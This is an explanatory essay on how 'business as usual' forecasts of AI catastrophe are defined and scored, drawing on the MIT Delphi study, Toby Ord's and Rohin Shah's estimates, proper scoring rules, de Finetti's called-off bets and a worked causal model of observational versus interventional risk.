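# Business-as-usual forecasts about AI: when "if nothing changes" is coherent and how it can be scored

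## What a business-as-usual forecast is, and how forecasts are scored

A business-as-usual forecast gives the probability of an outcome, assuming that nobody adopts a new policy or safeguard, or that institutions stay as they are. Many forecasts about AI risk take this form. A typical question is "If no government adopts new AI rules before the end of 2030, how likely is an AI-caused disaster by then?" The outcome is the disaster, which needs a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage, before anyone can tell whether it has happened. The condition is that no government adopts new rules. The end of 2030 is the deadline for both the outcome and the condition.

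In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts for business-as-usual forecasts of harm from AI (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. The "Business as Usual" condition assumed that organizations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific ...". The forecasts covered the five years to late 2030 and used a five-point severity scale. Its top level, catastrophic harm, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10%. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattack or weapons design, it was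 21.5%.

The experts also answered under a second condition, "Pragmatic Mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts against the risks. Under this condition, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Saeri and colleagues kept both descriptions short because they feared that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers. They concede that different experts may have pictured different policy packages.

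Neither 21.5% nor 12% is a prediction of what will happen. That requires an all-things-considered forecast, which drops the business-as-usual condition and allows for people's likely responses. A "response" here is any action by governments, companies or the public that the business-as-usual condition rules out. Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 equally likely futures up to the end of 2030 and sorts them as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

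| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Response | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The business-as-usual forecast comes from the top row alone and is 40 of 200 futures, or 20%. The all-things-considered forecast comes from the bottom row and is 80 of 1,000, or 8%. Suppose a second forecaster agrees that the risk is 20% without a response and 5% with one, but thinks governments are slow and puts the chance of a response at 20% instead of 80%. The second all-things-considered forecast is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, about double the first, even though the forecasters disagree only about whether governments will respond. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that hidden differences like this explain at least some of the wide spread in published estimates of AI risk. A commenter on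 the essay adds that many forecasts with no stated condition are best read as forecasts of a "default trajectory", which would make them business-as-usual forecasts.

A decision-maker, such as a minister deciding whether to legislate, would want the 20% rather than the 8% because the 8% already contains a guess about what the minister will do. It is low largely because the forecaster expects action. If the minister took it as reassurance and persuaded everyone else not to act, the risk would be 20%. Comparing the two rows, 20% and 5%, is more useful because it gives some idea of how much inaction would raise the risk. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, sets up decision advice in the same way, comparing the probability of war if troops move with the probability of war if they stay. Climate forecasters have long done this too. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional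 Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's temperature projections for several pollution scenarios. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion paper to the Delphi study about how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reports the business-as-usual figures because they show the harm that experts expect if companies add no AI-specific safeguards.

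### Conditional probability and intervention

Write Y for the outcome and R for a response. The standard definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(Y | no R) = P(Y and no R) / P(no R)

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20, the same 20% as before. The definition works only if P(no R) is above zero. A forecaster who is certain that governments will respond gives the top row zero probability, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

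Some philosophers think this is a fault in the definition. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that a conditional probability can be definite even when the probability of the condition is zero, vague or undefined. He mentions that people may have no probability for their own future actions while they are still deliberating. A minister who is still deciding whether to pass a law may therefore have no probability for passing it, yet can sensibly ask how dangerous the world would be without it. Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as the basic notion and deriving unconditional probability from it. The ratio then remains as a constraint that applies whenever both of its terms are sharply defined and the denominator is not zero. This makes the forecast meaningful even when its condition has probability zero, but doesn't give the forecaster a way to calculate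 it in that case.

P(Y | do(no R)), which uses the do() operator from the theory of causal models, is the probability of the outcome if something blocked the response and left everything else alone. It differs from ordinary conditioning, which considers only the futures in which no response happens to occur, because do() considers all futures and removes the response from each.

In the usual illustration, a low barometer reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely. P(Y | no R) is the observational conditional and P(Y | do(no R)) is the interventional conditional, and they can differ whenever the futures without a response also differ from the rest in some other way. For example, if AI gave governments little cause for alarm in the 200 futures in the top row, the 20% would understate how likely Y is when governments do nothing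 despite real cause for alarm. The minister who asks what would happen if governments did nothing needs the interventional conditional, but the table gives only the observational one.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

The most familiar way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

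Squaring may look arbitrary, but it has a property that simpler rules lack. Let p be the probability the forecaster actually believes and q the one the forecaster reports. The loss the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the lower line does not contain q, so the forecaster's report does not affect it. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected loss. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a loss of 0.16 from reporting 20%, 0.25 from reporting 50% to raise alarm, and about 0.18 from reporting 5% to sound calm.

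A scoring rule is proper if reporting your true probability gives the best expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, every other report gives a worse expected score. It is easy to invent a rule that isn't proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of one in six scores 0.72 on average. A forecast of 5% scores 0.80, and a forecast of zero scores higher still, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

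Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. The difference matters here because many forecasters give AI catastrophes very small probabilities. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who said 0.1% has a Brier loss of 0.998, and one who said 1% has a barely smaller loss of 0.980. Their log scores are −6.9 and −4.6, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity.

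Under either rule, a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The forecaster who gave 20% to a disaster that then happened has a poor score but may have judged the odds correctly. Only an average over many questions separates skill from luck, and the question about an AI disaster by 2030 resolves only once.

The proof also assumes that p stays fixed while q varies, meaning that what the forecaster says does not change how likely the event is. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on the value of information, one of the founding works on proper scoring. The paper's fourth assumption, quoted by Boeken and colleagues, is that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the paper's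 first problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. Weather forecasts meet the assumption, but a forecast of an AI disaster may not, because governments that read it may act on it and so make it wrong.

### Called-off bets and voided questions

The Brier score, as it stands, applies to an event that either happens or does not. A business-as-usual forecast has a third possibility, that its condition fails. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the classical treatment of that case by interpreting a conditional probability as the fair price of a called-off bet. The bet wins if both the condition and the outcome come true, loses if only the condition does, and is called off, with the stake returned, if the condition fails. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces the idea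 to a typescript of September 1928, where de Finetti's example is a bet that a coin, if thrown, will show heads. If nobody throws the coin, the statement "if I throw it, it will show heads" is true in formal logic because its first half is false, but no one could claim to have won the bet. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, de Finetti used the example of a football match on which bets are void if the match is drawn.

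The same problem arises with AI forecasts. If governments do adopt new rules, then "if no rules are adopted, there will be a disaster" is true in formal logic, and so is "if no rules are adopted, there will be no disaster". De Finetti's third value, called "insignificant" in the 1928 typescript, avoids this by making both statements neither true nor false.

The ratio formula follows from the bet. In a Paris lecture published in 1937, de Finetti derived it from a system of linear equations for the bettor's gains, as Baratgin sets out, but a shorter route uses tickets. Let c be the fair price, in dollars, of a called-off bet that pays $1 if there is a disaster and no response. Compare it with two simpler purchases: one ticket that pays $1 if there is a disaster and no response, worth $0.04 to the forecaster in the table, and c tickets that each pay $1 if there is a response, worth $0.80 apiece.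 The simple tickets pay exactly what the called-off bet pays in every future, refund included. Their prices must therefore match:

c = 0.04 + 0.80c, so c = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20

A forecaster who kept to the two ticket prices but paid $0.30 for the called-off bet could be made to lose money for certain. An opponent could sell the forecaster the bet for $0.30, buy the equivalent tickets from the forecaster for 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.80 = $0.28, and keep two cents whatever happened. De Finetti called degrees of belief incoherent if they allow such a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person can always refuse to bet, and philosophers still dispute how much the possibility of a loss proves about rational belief.

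The tickets also show what goes wrong when the condition has probability zero. If the forecaster is sure of a response, the first ticket is worth nothing and the others are worth $1 each. The equation then becomes c = c, so every price is fair, because the refund is certain.

Forecasting platforms also use a version of the called-off bet. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format that joins a "parent" question, the condition, to a "child" question, the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores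 only the forecast that matches how the parent resolved. If Bing fell short, the 44% forecast would be scored like any other, and the 56% forecast would be voided and receive no score.

Voiding does not by itself reward dishonesty if the forecaster cannot influence whether the question is voided, but it does weaken the incentive to be honest. For the forecaster in the table, who believes the probability is 20%, reporting 50% on a question that is certain to be scored would add 0.09 to their expected Brier score. If there is an 80% chance that a response voids the question, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. At a 99% chance, it is below 0.001.

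Business-as-usual forecasts about AI therefore face problems of coherence and scoring. The coherence problem is whether "no response" still describes a definite set of futures when the harm, its early signs or the forecast itself would provoke a response. This is a broader sense of coherence than de Finetti's, which concerned the consistency of betting prices. The scoring problem is how to check such a forecast, or reward an honest one, when the question will most likely be voided.

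## What AI risk estimates hold fixed when they assume no change

Whether "no response" describes a definite set of futures depends first on its wording, which varies widely among published AI risk estimates. One assumes that no government or company adds a safeguard, while another assumes only that a small community of safety researchers does nothing more. People often quote the resulting numbers side by side as if they were estimates of the same thing.

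### The MIT Delphi study

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), documents its business-as-usual condition more fully than most. Its experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds of questions, held in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigations. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The figure for each risk is the average share of points that its raters put on the top level, catastrophic harm.

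| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | about 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | about 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | about 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | about 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion. They don't cover the possibility that the whole panel is wrong, or that its members had different conditions in mind. Pragmatic mitigations reduce the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks stay above 5%.

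The business-as-usual condition assumes that existing practices continue and that no new AI-specific mitigations are added, but it allows many other changes. AI systems can become more capable and spread to more users. Courts can apply ordinary negligence law to harm from AI, since that law is not specific to AI. Members of the public can stop using a chatbot they distrust, because the condition refers only to organizations and governments.

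Other cases are harder to classify. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but many of the Act's duties take effect only years later. One careful expert answering in September 2025 could have counted those duties as existing practice because the law had already passed, while another could have counted them as additional mitigations because companies did not yet have to comply.

"Pragmatic Mitigations" is even looser, because it names no particular measures. In a pilot with six experts, Saeri and colleagues found that participants took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, as intended. In the written comments, one expert's list for discrimination by AI systems was "bias audits, diverse training data, human oversight, and basic regulatory compliance". The last item sounds more like business as usual, since it means obeying rules that already exist.

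Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in what experts pictured add noise to comparisons between the two scenarios. Suppose two experts agree that a risk is 20% with no new safeguards, 14% if companies test their models more thoroughly, and 6% if a law also makes the tests binding. If one pictures only the testing and the other pictures the law as well, they report 14% and 6%. A reader would think they disagree about AI, when they only interpreted the question differently.

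The same problem affects the differences between risks. The mitigated figure is lower by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and about 7 for power centralization. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks fall further than others: experts may find them more tractable, mitigations may already be underway, or higher starting figures may have more room to fall. Their design cannot separate these, so the larger drop doesn't show that competitive dynamics is easier to fix. If mitigations already underway explain the difference, some experts must have left them out of the business-as-usual world, even though that condition includes existing practices.

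The no-change condition nearly assumes one of the 24 risks, governance failure, which the study defines as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. If AI advances for five years while governments add nothing, oversight falls behind almost by definition. The panel's figure of about 14% for catastrophic harm from governance failure is therefore best read as the chance that such a failure turns out to be catastrophic, and readers can infer little from it about how likely the failure is.

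### Why the 18 figures do not add up to one

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from 18 risks at 10% or more that some catastrophe is nearly certain. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If every catastrophe in the study were part of a single event, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The published averages are compatible with anything between these two numbers, and with some values above 85%.

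Comparison with other forecasts is also difficult because they define catastrophe differently. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The main tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts tried to change the minds of "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions), and vice versa. Its threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, compared with a million in the Delphi study, where experts could also assign the top level to an outcome with no deaths, on the basis of financial loss or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

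The tournament also had no business-as-usual condition, so its forecasts already allowed for responses. That can explain only a little of the gap, because even with pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is more than 30 times the highest tournament figure. The rest must come from differences in the threshold and in who answered. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

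### Toby Ord's two figures

The philosopher Toby Ord has given two estimates of existential risk that differ only in how seriously they assume people will take the risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, for example through extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The figure covers all causes, including AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that 1 in 6 is "not a business as usual estimate", because it allows for a good chance that humanity will take the risks seriously. If people carry on mostly ignoring them, Ord's figure is about 1 in 3.

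Ord compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought humanity would probably remove one, and could remove practically both if it "really got [its] act together". His two figures alone are consistent with either a response that is certain to come and halves the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, or a 50% chance of a response that removes all of it. The bullet analogy suggests something nearer the first, but a government deciding how hard to try would want to know which one Ord expects.

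For AI alone, Ord gave 1 in 10: a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. This estimate also allows for humanity's response to the risk. Ord did not give a business-as-usual figure for AI in the interview, and doubling the 1 in 10 to get one would assume that the response halves every risk. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes deliberate misuse of AI or only systems that pursue goals of their own.

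Ord finds business as usual hard to define. A forecaster could hold safety efforts at their present level or let them continue on their present trajectory, and the two differ if the field is growing. If 500 people work on AI safety today and the number grows by 25% a year, there will be 500 after five years on the first reading and about 1,500 on the second. MIT's public page on the Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has the same ambiguity. Its headline finding describes the 18 risks "under current trajectories", but the formal condition allows no additional mitigations, regardless of the trend.

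This is partly why Ord made 1 in 6 the main estimate. People normally use a probability to mean an all-things-considered forecast, which doesn't require anyone to define a trend. Ord admits that such a forecast is awkward in its own way, since someone writing a book that urges action has to guess whether readers will take the advice. A commenter on MichaelA's post suggested giving several figures instead: one for the current trajectory, one for a wiser society and one for a society that makes major mistakes.

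### "Without additional intervention"

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. In the summary of *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gives an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against people, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists". Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and they included many of the people then working on extinction risk from AI.

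This forecast of 10% rules out only extra work by one group of people, so it is not the business-as-usual forecast it appears to be. Everyone else can still respond, and Shah's optimism depends on their doing so. Shah expects AI to develop gradually and to fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, and expects AI researchers to fix the underlying problems instead of patching over them. Shah cites fairness as a precedent, because a large field of research grew to address it once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Shah also expects AI developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

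Many of these corrections are new safeguards that the Delphi condition would exclude. Shah's estimate under that condition would presumably have been higher than 10%, though the interview doesn't show by how much. The estimate also covers a narrower outcome, since Shah considered only disasters caused by AI systems that pursue goals other than ours.

People drop much of this when they repeat the number. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". This omits the words "from current longtermists", so a reader could easily think the 90% applies even if nobody does anything more.

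### Clauses about the pace of science

AI Impacts also runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. They asked when machines will outperform humans at every task, and told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. That assumption rules out a war that closes the laboratories, and presumably a government ban on AI research, but it leaves room for safety rules, liability laws and new safeguards inside companies.

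The clause is part of the timing questions. The survey's best-known risk figure, a median of about 5% for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, comes from a separate question without the clause, so it is closer to an all-things-considered forecast. The 2023 round was still the standard reference in mid-2025. In the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) knew of only two other such surveys, both from 2022.

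Other forecasters fix the speed of AI progress instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predict that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI capabilities advance rapidly than if they advance slowly. Banks and police forces can respond in both cases, so the 52% difference already accounts for whatever defenses the experts expect. A business-as-usual forecast would leave out those defenses and could give a much larger difference.

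One way to compare these clauses is to ask which events could happen without breaking them:

| Estimate | A company adds a new AI safeguard | A government passes a new AI law | Governments halt AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | No | No | No |
| Ord's 1 in 3 | Only if minor | Only if minor | No |
| Ord's 1 in 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shah's 90% | Yes | Yes, unless longtermists bring it about | Yes, unless longtermists bring it about |
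| Grace and colleagues, timing of AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grace and colleagues, extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Yes | Yes, if progress stays rapid | No |

Only the first two rows are business-as-usual forecasts in the sense of holding back responses generally, and they cover different outcomes over different periods.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

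The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of these numbers should guide governments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to use past frequencies, as insurers do, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. The second is to use a model. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

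Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough to decide which forecasters to trust, because scoring barely detects those who overestimate rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the log score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

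This argument was aimed at extinction estimates and is strongest there. It is weaker for the Delphi figures, because some of the harms in that study, such as large financial losses from cybercrime, already happen. Errors in estimates of that size are also much easier to detect. Suppose a panel gave 20% to each of 20 unrelated events whose true chance was 1%. The panel would expect four of them to happen, and most likely none would. If the panel had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 1%. A few dozen questions could therefore expose an exaggeration of this size if someone could score them, but business-as-usual questions are difficult to score.

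Narayanan and Kapoor also say that policymakers should ignore surveys that present only aggregate numbers, and that forecasters should explain their process and evidence. Saeri and colleagues partly do this by publishing experts' written reasons for each risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk. One commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

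According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the unknowns in AI concern technological progress and governance. A business-as-usual condition would simplify forecasting by assuming away the unknowns about governance, but only if someone can describe a world in which AI development continues with no further safety effort.

### Is there a baseline without safety work?

Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that there is no such world. For asteroids, the baseline is easy to define as the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. For AI, leaving out human action removes the risk altogether, since people build the AI. Forecasters therefore seem to imagine AI becoming more capable while safety does not improve. The commenter called this "hopelessly unrealistic", because a chatbot that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so companies make their systems more controllable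 and reliable as a normal part of product development.

The best reply to this objection is that a well-worded clause does not require forecasters to imagine a world without safety work. The Delphi condition excludes additional measures but lets existing practices continue. A company that already tests its models and corrects their mistakes keeps doing so, and the engineering that makes a product follow instructions is part of the baseline. The objection does succeed against any forecast that assumes no safety work at all.

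Product development also leaves many risks that additional measures could reduce. Customers pay for a system that does what they ask, which protects them better than it protects anyone else. A system that competently helps a criminal with a cyberattack has done what its user wanted. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A world in which companies do only what is profitable is therefore a meaningful baseline, and it could be dangerous.

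The commenter contrasted AI with climate change, where the baseline seems clear because nobody cuts their own emissions for the sake of the climate without some incentive. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* does credit human action with bringing emissions below business as usual. Yet a household that buys solar panels only because they are cheaper than grid power also lowers emissions. Climate forecasters can largely avoid arguing about motives because they write their scenarios as numbered paths for greenhouse gases up to 2100, and anyone can check which path the world is on, whatever the reasons. AI safety has no single quantity like this, so its forecasters have to describe the baseline in words such as "additional" and "existing".

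Additional safety measures are hard to separate from ordinary product development because the same work often serves both safety and sales. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. AI companies adopted it widely because it made chatbots more useful. A forecaster in 2017 who assumed no additional safety measures, and counted this method as one, would have excluded much of the ordinary product development of the following years.

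Some people also belong to both groups. Shah later joined Google DeepMind and, in a later interview with Wiblin, described company safety teams as "probably the biggest force" for making AI systems safe on a technical level. In 2019, "current longtermists" may have been separable from the AI researchers who would fix problems as they arose. Once some of those longtermists work for AI companies, removing their contribution also removes part of the companies' own engineering.

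The hardest case is an existing practice that produces new safeguards. Suppose a company has a rule that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons and adds a filter if the model fails. The Delphi condition assumes both that existing practices continue and that nobody adds AI-specific mitigations. If a model fails the test in 2027, the first assumption means the company adds the filter, which the second rules out. Some leading AI companies have published safety policies of roughly this form, so the conflict is realistic. If the filter mattered as much for dangerous capabilities as the whole package of pragmatic mitigations does, two experts with identical views about AI could answer 21.5% and 12% to the same business-as-usual question. Forecasters could remove this ambiguity by stating whether they hold fixed the company's rules or the safeguards it has in place on a given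 date.

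## When the danger itself would provoke a response

A company whose rules require it to add a filter whenever a model fails a safety test responds to danger almost automatically. Governments and the public are less predictable, but they too are more likely to act when alarmed. A business-as-usual condition assumes that the danger doesn't trigger these responses, and the forecast depends on how the forecaster imagines that happening.

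A model with four yes-or-no variables shows how much this can matter. D is whether AI systems are highly dangerous, which nobody can observe directly. W is a visible warning, such as a serious accident. R is a response, as before, and Y is a catastrophe. High danger makes a warning more likely, a warning makes a response more likely, and the chance of catastrophe depends on both the danger and the response. The numbers are illustrative:

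- The danger is high with probability 0.3.
- A warning appears with probability 0.8 if the danger is high and 0.1 if it is low.
- A response follows with probability 0.9 after a warning and 0.1 without one.
- Under high danger, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 without a response and 0.1 with one. Under low danger it is zero.

Multiplying these probabilities sorts 10,000 imagined futures into eight groups. For example, 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2,160 futures have high danger, a warning and a response. A tenth of those end in catastrophe.

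| Danger | Warning | Response | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | 2,160 | 216 |
| High | Yes | No | 240 | 120 |
| High | No | Yes | 60 | 6 |
| High | No | No | 540 | 270 |
| Low | Yes | Yes | 630 | 0 |
| Low | Yes | No | 70 | 0 |
| Low | No | Yes | 630 | 0 |
| Low | No | No | 5,670 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10,000 | 612 |

### Three readings of "if nobody responds"

The all-things-considered forecast is 612 out of 10,000, or 6.1%. The risk "if nobody responds" could be any of three other numbers.

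The observational conditional, P(Y | no R), is 6.0%, because 390 of the 240 + 540 + 70 + 5,670 = 6,520 futures without R are catastrophes.

The interventional conditional, P(Y | do(no R)), covers all 10,000. The danger is high in 3,000 of them, and half of those end in catastrophe when the response is blocked, so the risk is 15%.

A forecaster might also picture people ignoring a visible warning, as "nobody responds" suggests in ordinary speech. This is P(Y | W, no R). In 310 futures a warning appears and nobody responds, and 120 of those end in catastrophe, so the risk is 38.7%.

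All three answers are correct and follow from the same beliefs about AI. A minister drawing up a policy before anything has gone wrong needs the 15%, while one deciding what to do after an accident needs the 38.7%. The 6.0% is of little use to either, but the standard formula for conditional probability gives that figure, and the wording of a typical business-as-usual question, including the one in the Delphi study, does not rule it out.

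The observational figures are even more misleading when someone uses them to judge whether a response helps. Imposing a response in all 10,000 futures would leave 300 catastrophes, so by intervention a response cuts the risk from 15% to 3%. In the observational figures, however, a response looks useless or even slightly harmful. It occurs in 3,480 futures, and 222 of these end in catastrophe, so P(Y | R) is 6.4%, compared with 6.0% when nobody responds.

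The effect of responding disappears from the observational figures because people respond mostly when the danger is high. The danger is high in 64% of the futures with a response and in only 12% of those without one. The absence of a response is evidence that nobody saw anything alarming, and so that the danger was probably low. In this example, the benefit of responding almost exactly cancels out the extra danger in the futures where people respond.

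A response can also correlate with a harm because the harm provoked it. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight imagines a climate treaty that does nothing. If emissions rise, frightening changes in the climate lead voters to panic and demand the treaty, and it becomes law. Emissions are then more likely to have risen in futures with the treaty than in those without it. Conditional prediction markets have the same problem because their prices are conditional probabilities.

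In the four-variable model, a forecaster can recover the right answer by comparing like with like:

| | No response | Response |
|---|---|---|
| After a warning | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Without a warning | 4.3% | 0.9% |

In each row, the response removes four-fifths of the risk. Warnings appear in 31% of all futures. Weighting the no-response column by how common each row is gives 0.31 × 38.7% + 0.69 × 4.3% = 15%, the interventional figure. A survey could therefore ask experts for the risk with and without a warning and for the chance of a warning, then combine the answers.

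This works only because danger in the model affects the response solely through the public warning. If governments also acted on secret intelligence about AI systems, the futures in which they responded would still be more dangerous than the others in the same row, and the table would understate the benefit of responding. dynomight dislikes this kind of correction because it requires controlling for every variable that influences both the decision and the outcome, and for none that both of them influence, which is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

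### A minimum test of coherence

The observational figures must satisfy an accounting identity:

P(Y) = P(Y | R) × P(R) + P(Y | no R) × P(no R)

In the example, this is 6.4% × 0.348 + 6.0% × 0.652 = 6.1%. The identity holds because every catastrophe happens either with a response or without one. Catastrophes without a response cannot outnumber all catastrophes, so the business-as-usual forecast, P(Y | no R), can be at most P(Y) / P(no R), which here is 6.1% / 0.652, or about 9.4%.

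Suppose a forecaster reports an overall risk of 6.1%, a 65% chance that nobody responds, and a 15% risk if nobody does. These figures break the ceiling, so they cannot all describe the same sorted futures. The forecaster may still be right about AI, because 15% is the correct answer to the interventional question. When a set of numbers fails the test, the first thing to check is whether the forecaster changed the meaning of "if nobody responds" partway through.

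Passing the test proves less, because forecasts that disagree about the risk with the response blocked can all satisfy the identity. Another forecaster might report the same 6.0%, 6.4% and 6.1% while believing that responses are unrelated to the danger and make almost no difference. That forecaster would put the risk with the response blocked at about 6%, compared with 15% in the model.

Forecasts can also pass when the overall risk is calculated from the wrong inputs. Weighting the interventional figures, 15% and 3%, by the chance of each branch gives 0.652 × 15% + 0.348 × 3% = 10.8%. The three risks are then consistent, but the overall figure is about three-quarters too high. The calculation treats the response as equally likely in safe and dangerous futures, when it mostly occurs in dangerous ones.

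Readers of the Delphi study could easily make this mistake. Someone who thought pragmatic mitigations had an even chance of happening might average the panel's 21.5% and 12% for dangerous capabilities and put the overall risk at about 17%. But the experts' answers imply a lower overall risk if mitigations are more likely when AI proves dangerous and if the experts pictured both conditions as imposed from outside, which seems the natural reading.

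### When a response is certain

The observational forecast also depends on how alert governments are. In the next table, only the chance of a response after a warning varies, and AI itself is equally dangerous in every row.

| Chance of a response after a warning | P(Y given no R) | P(Y given do(no R)) | P(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0% | 15% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 15% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 6.0% | 15% | 6.1% |
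| 100% | 4.3% | 15% | 5.2% |

In the top row, a response is equally likely with or without a warning, so it carries no information about the danger and the two readings agree. As governments become more alert, the observational risk "if nobody responds" falls, even though AI is no safer.

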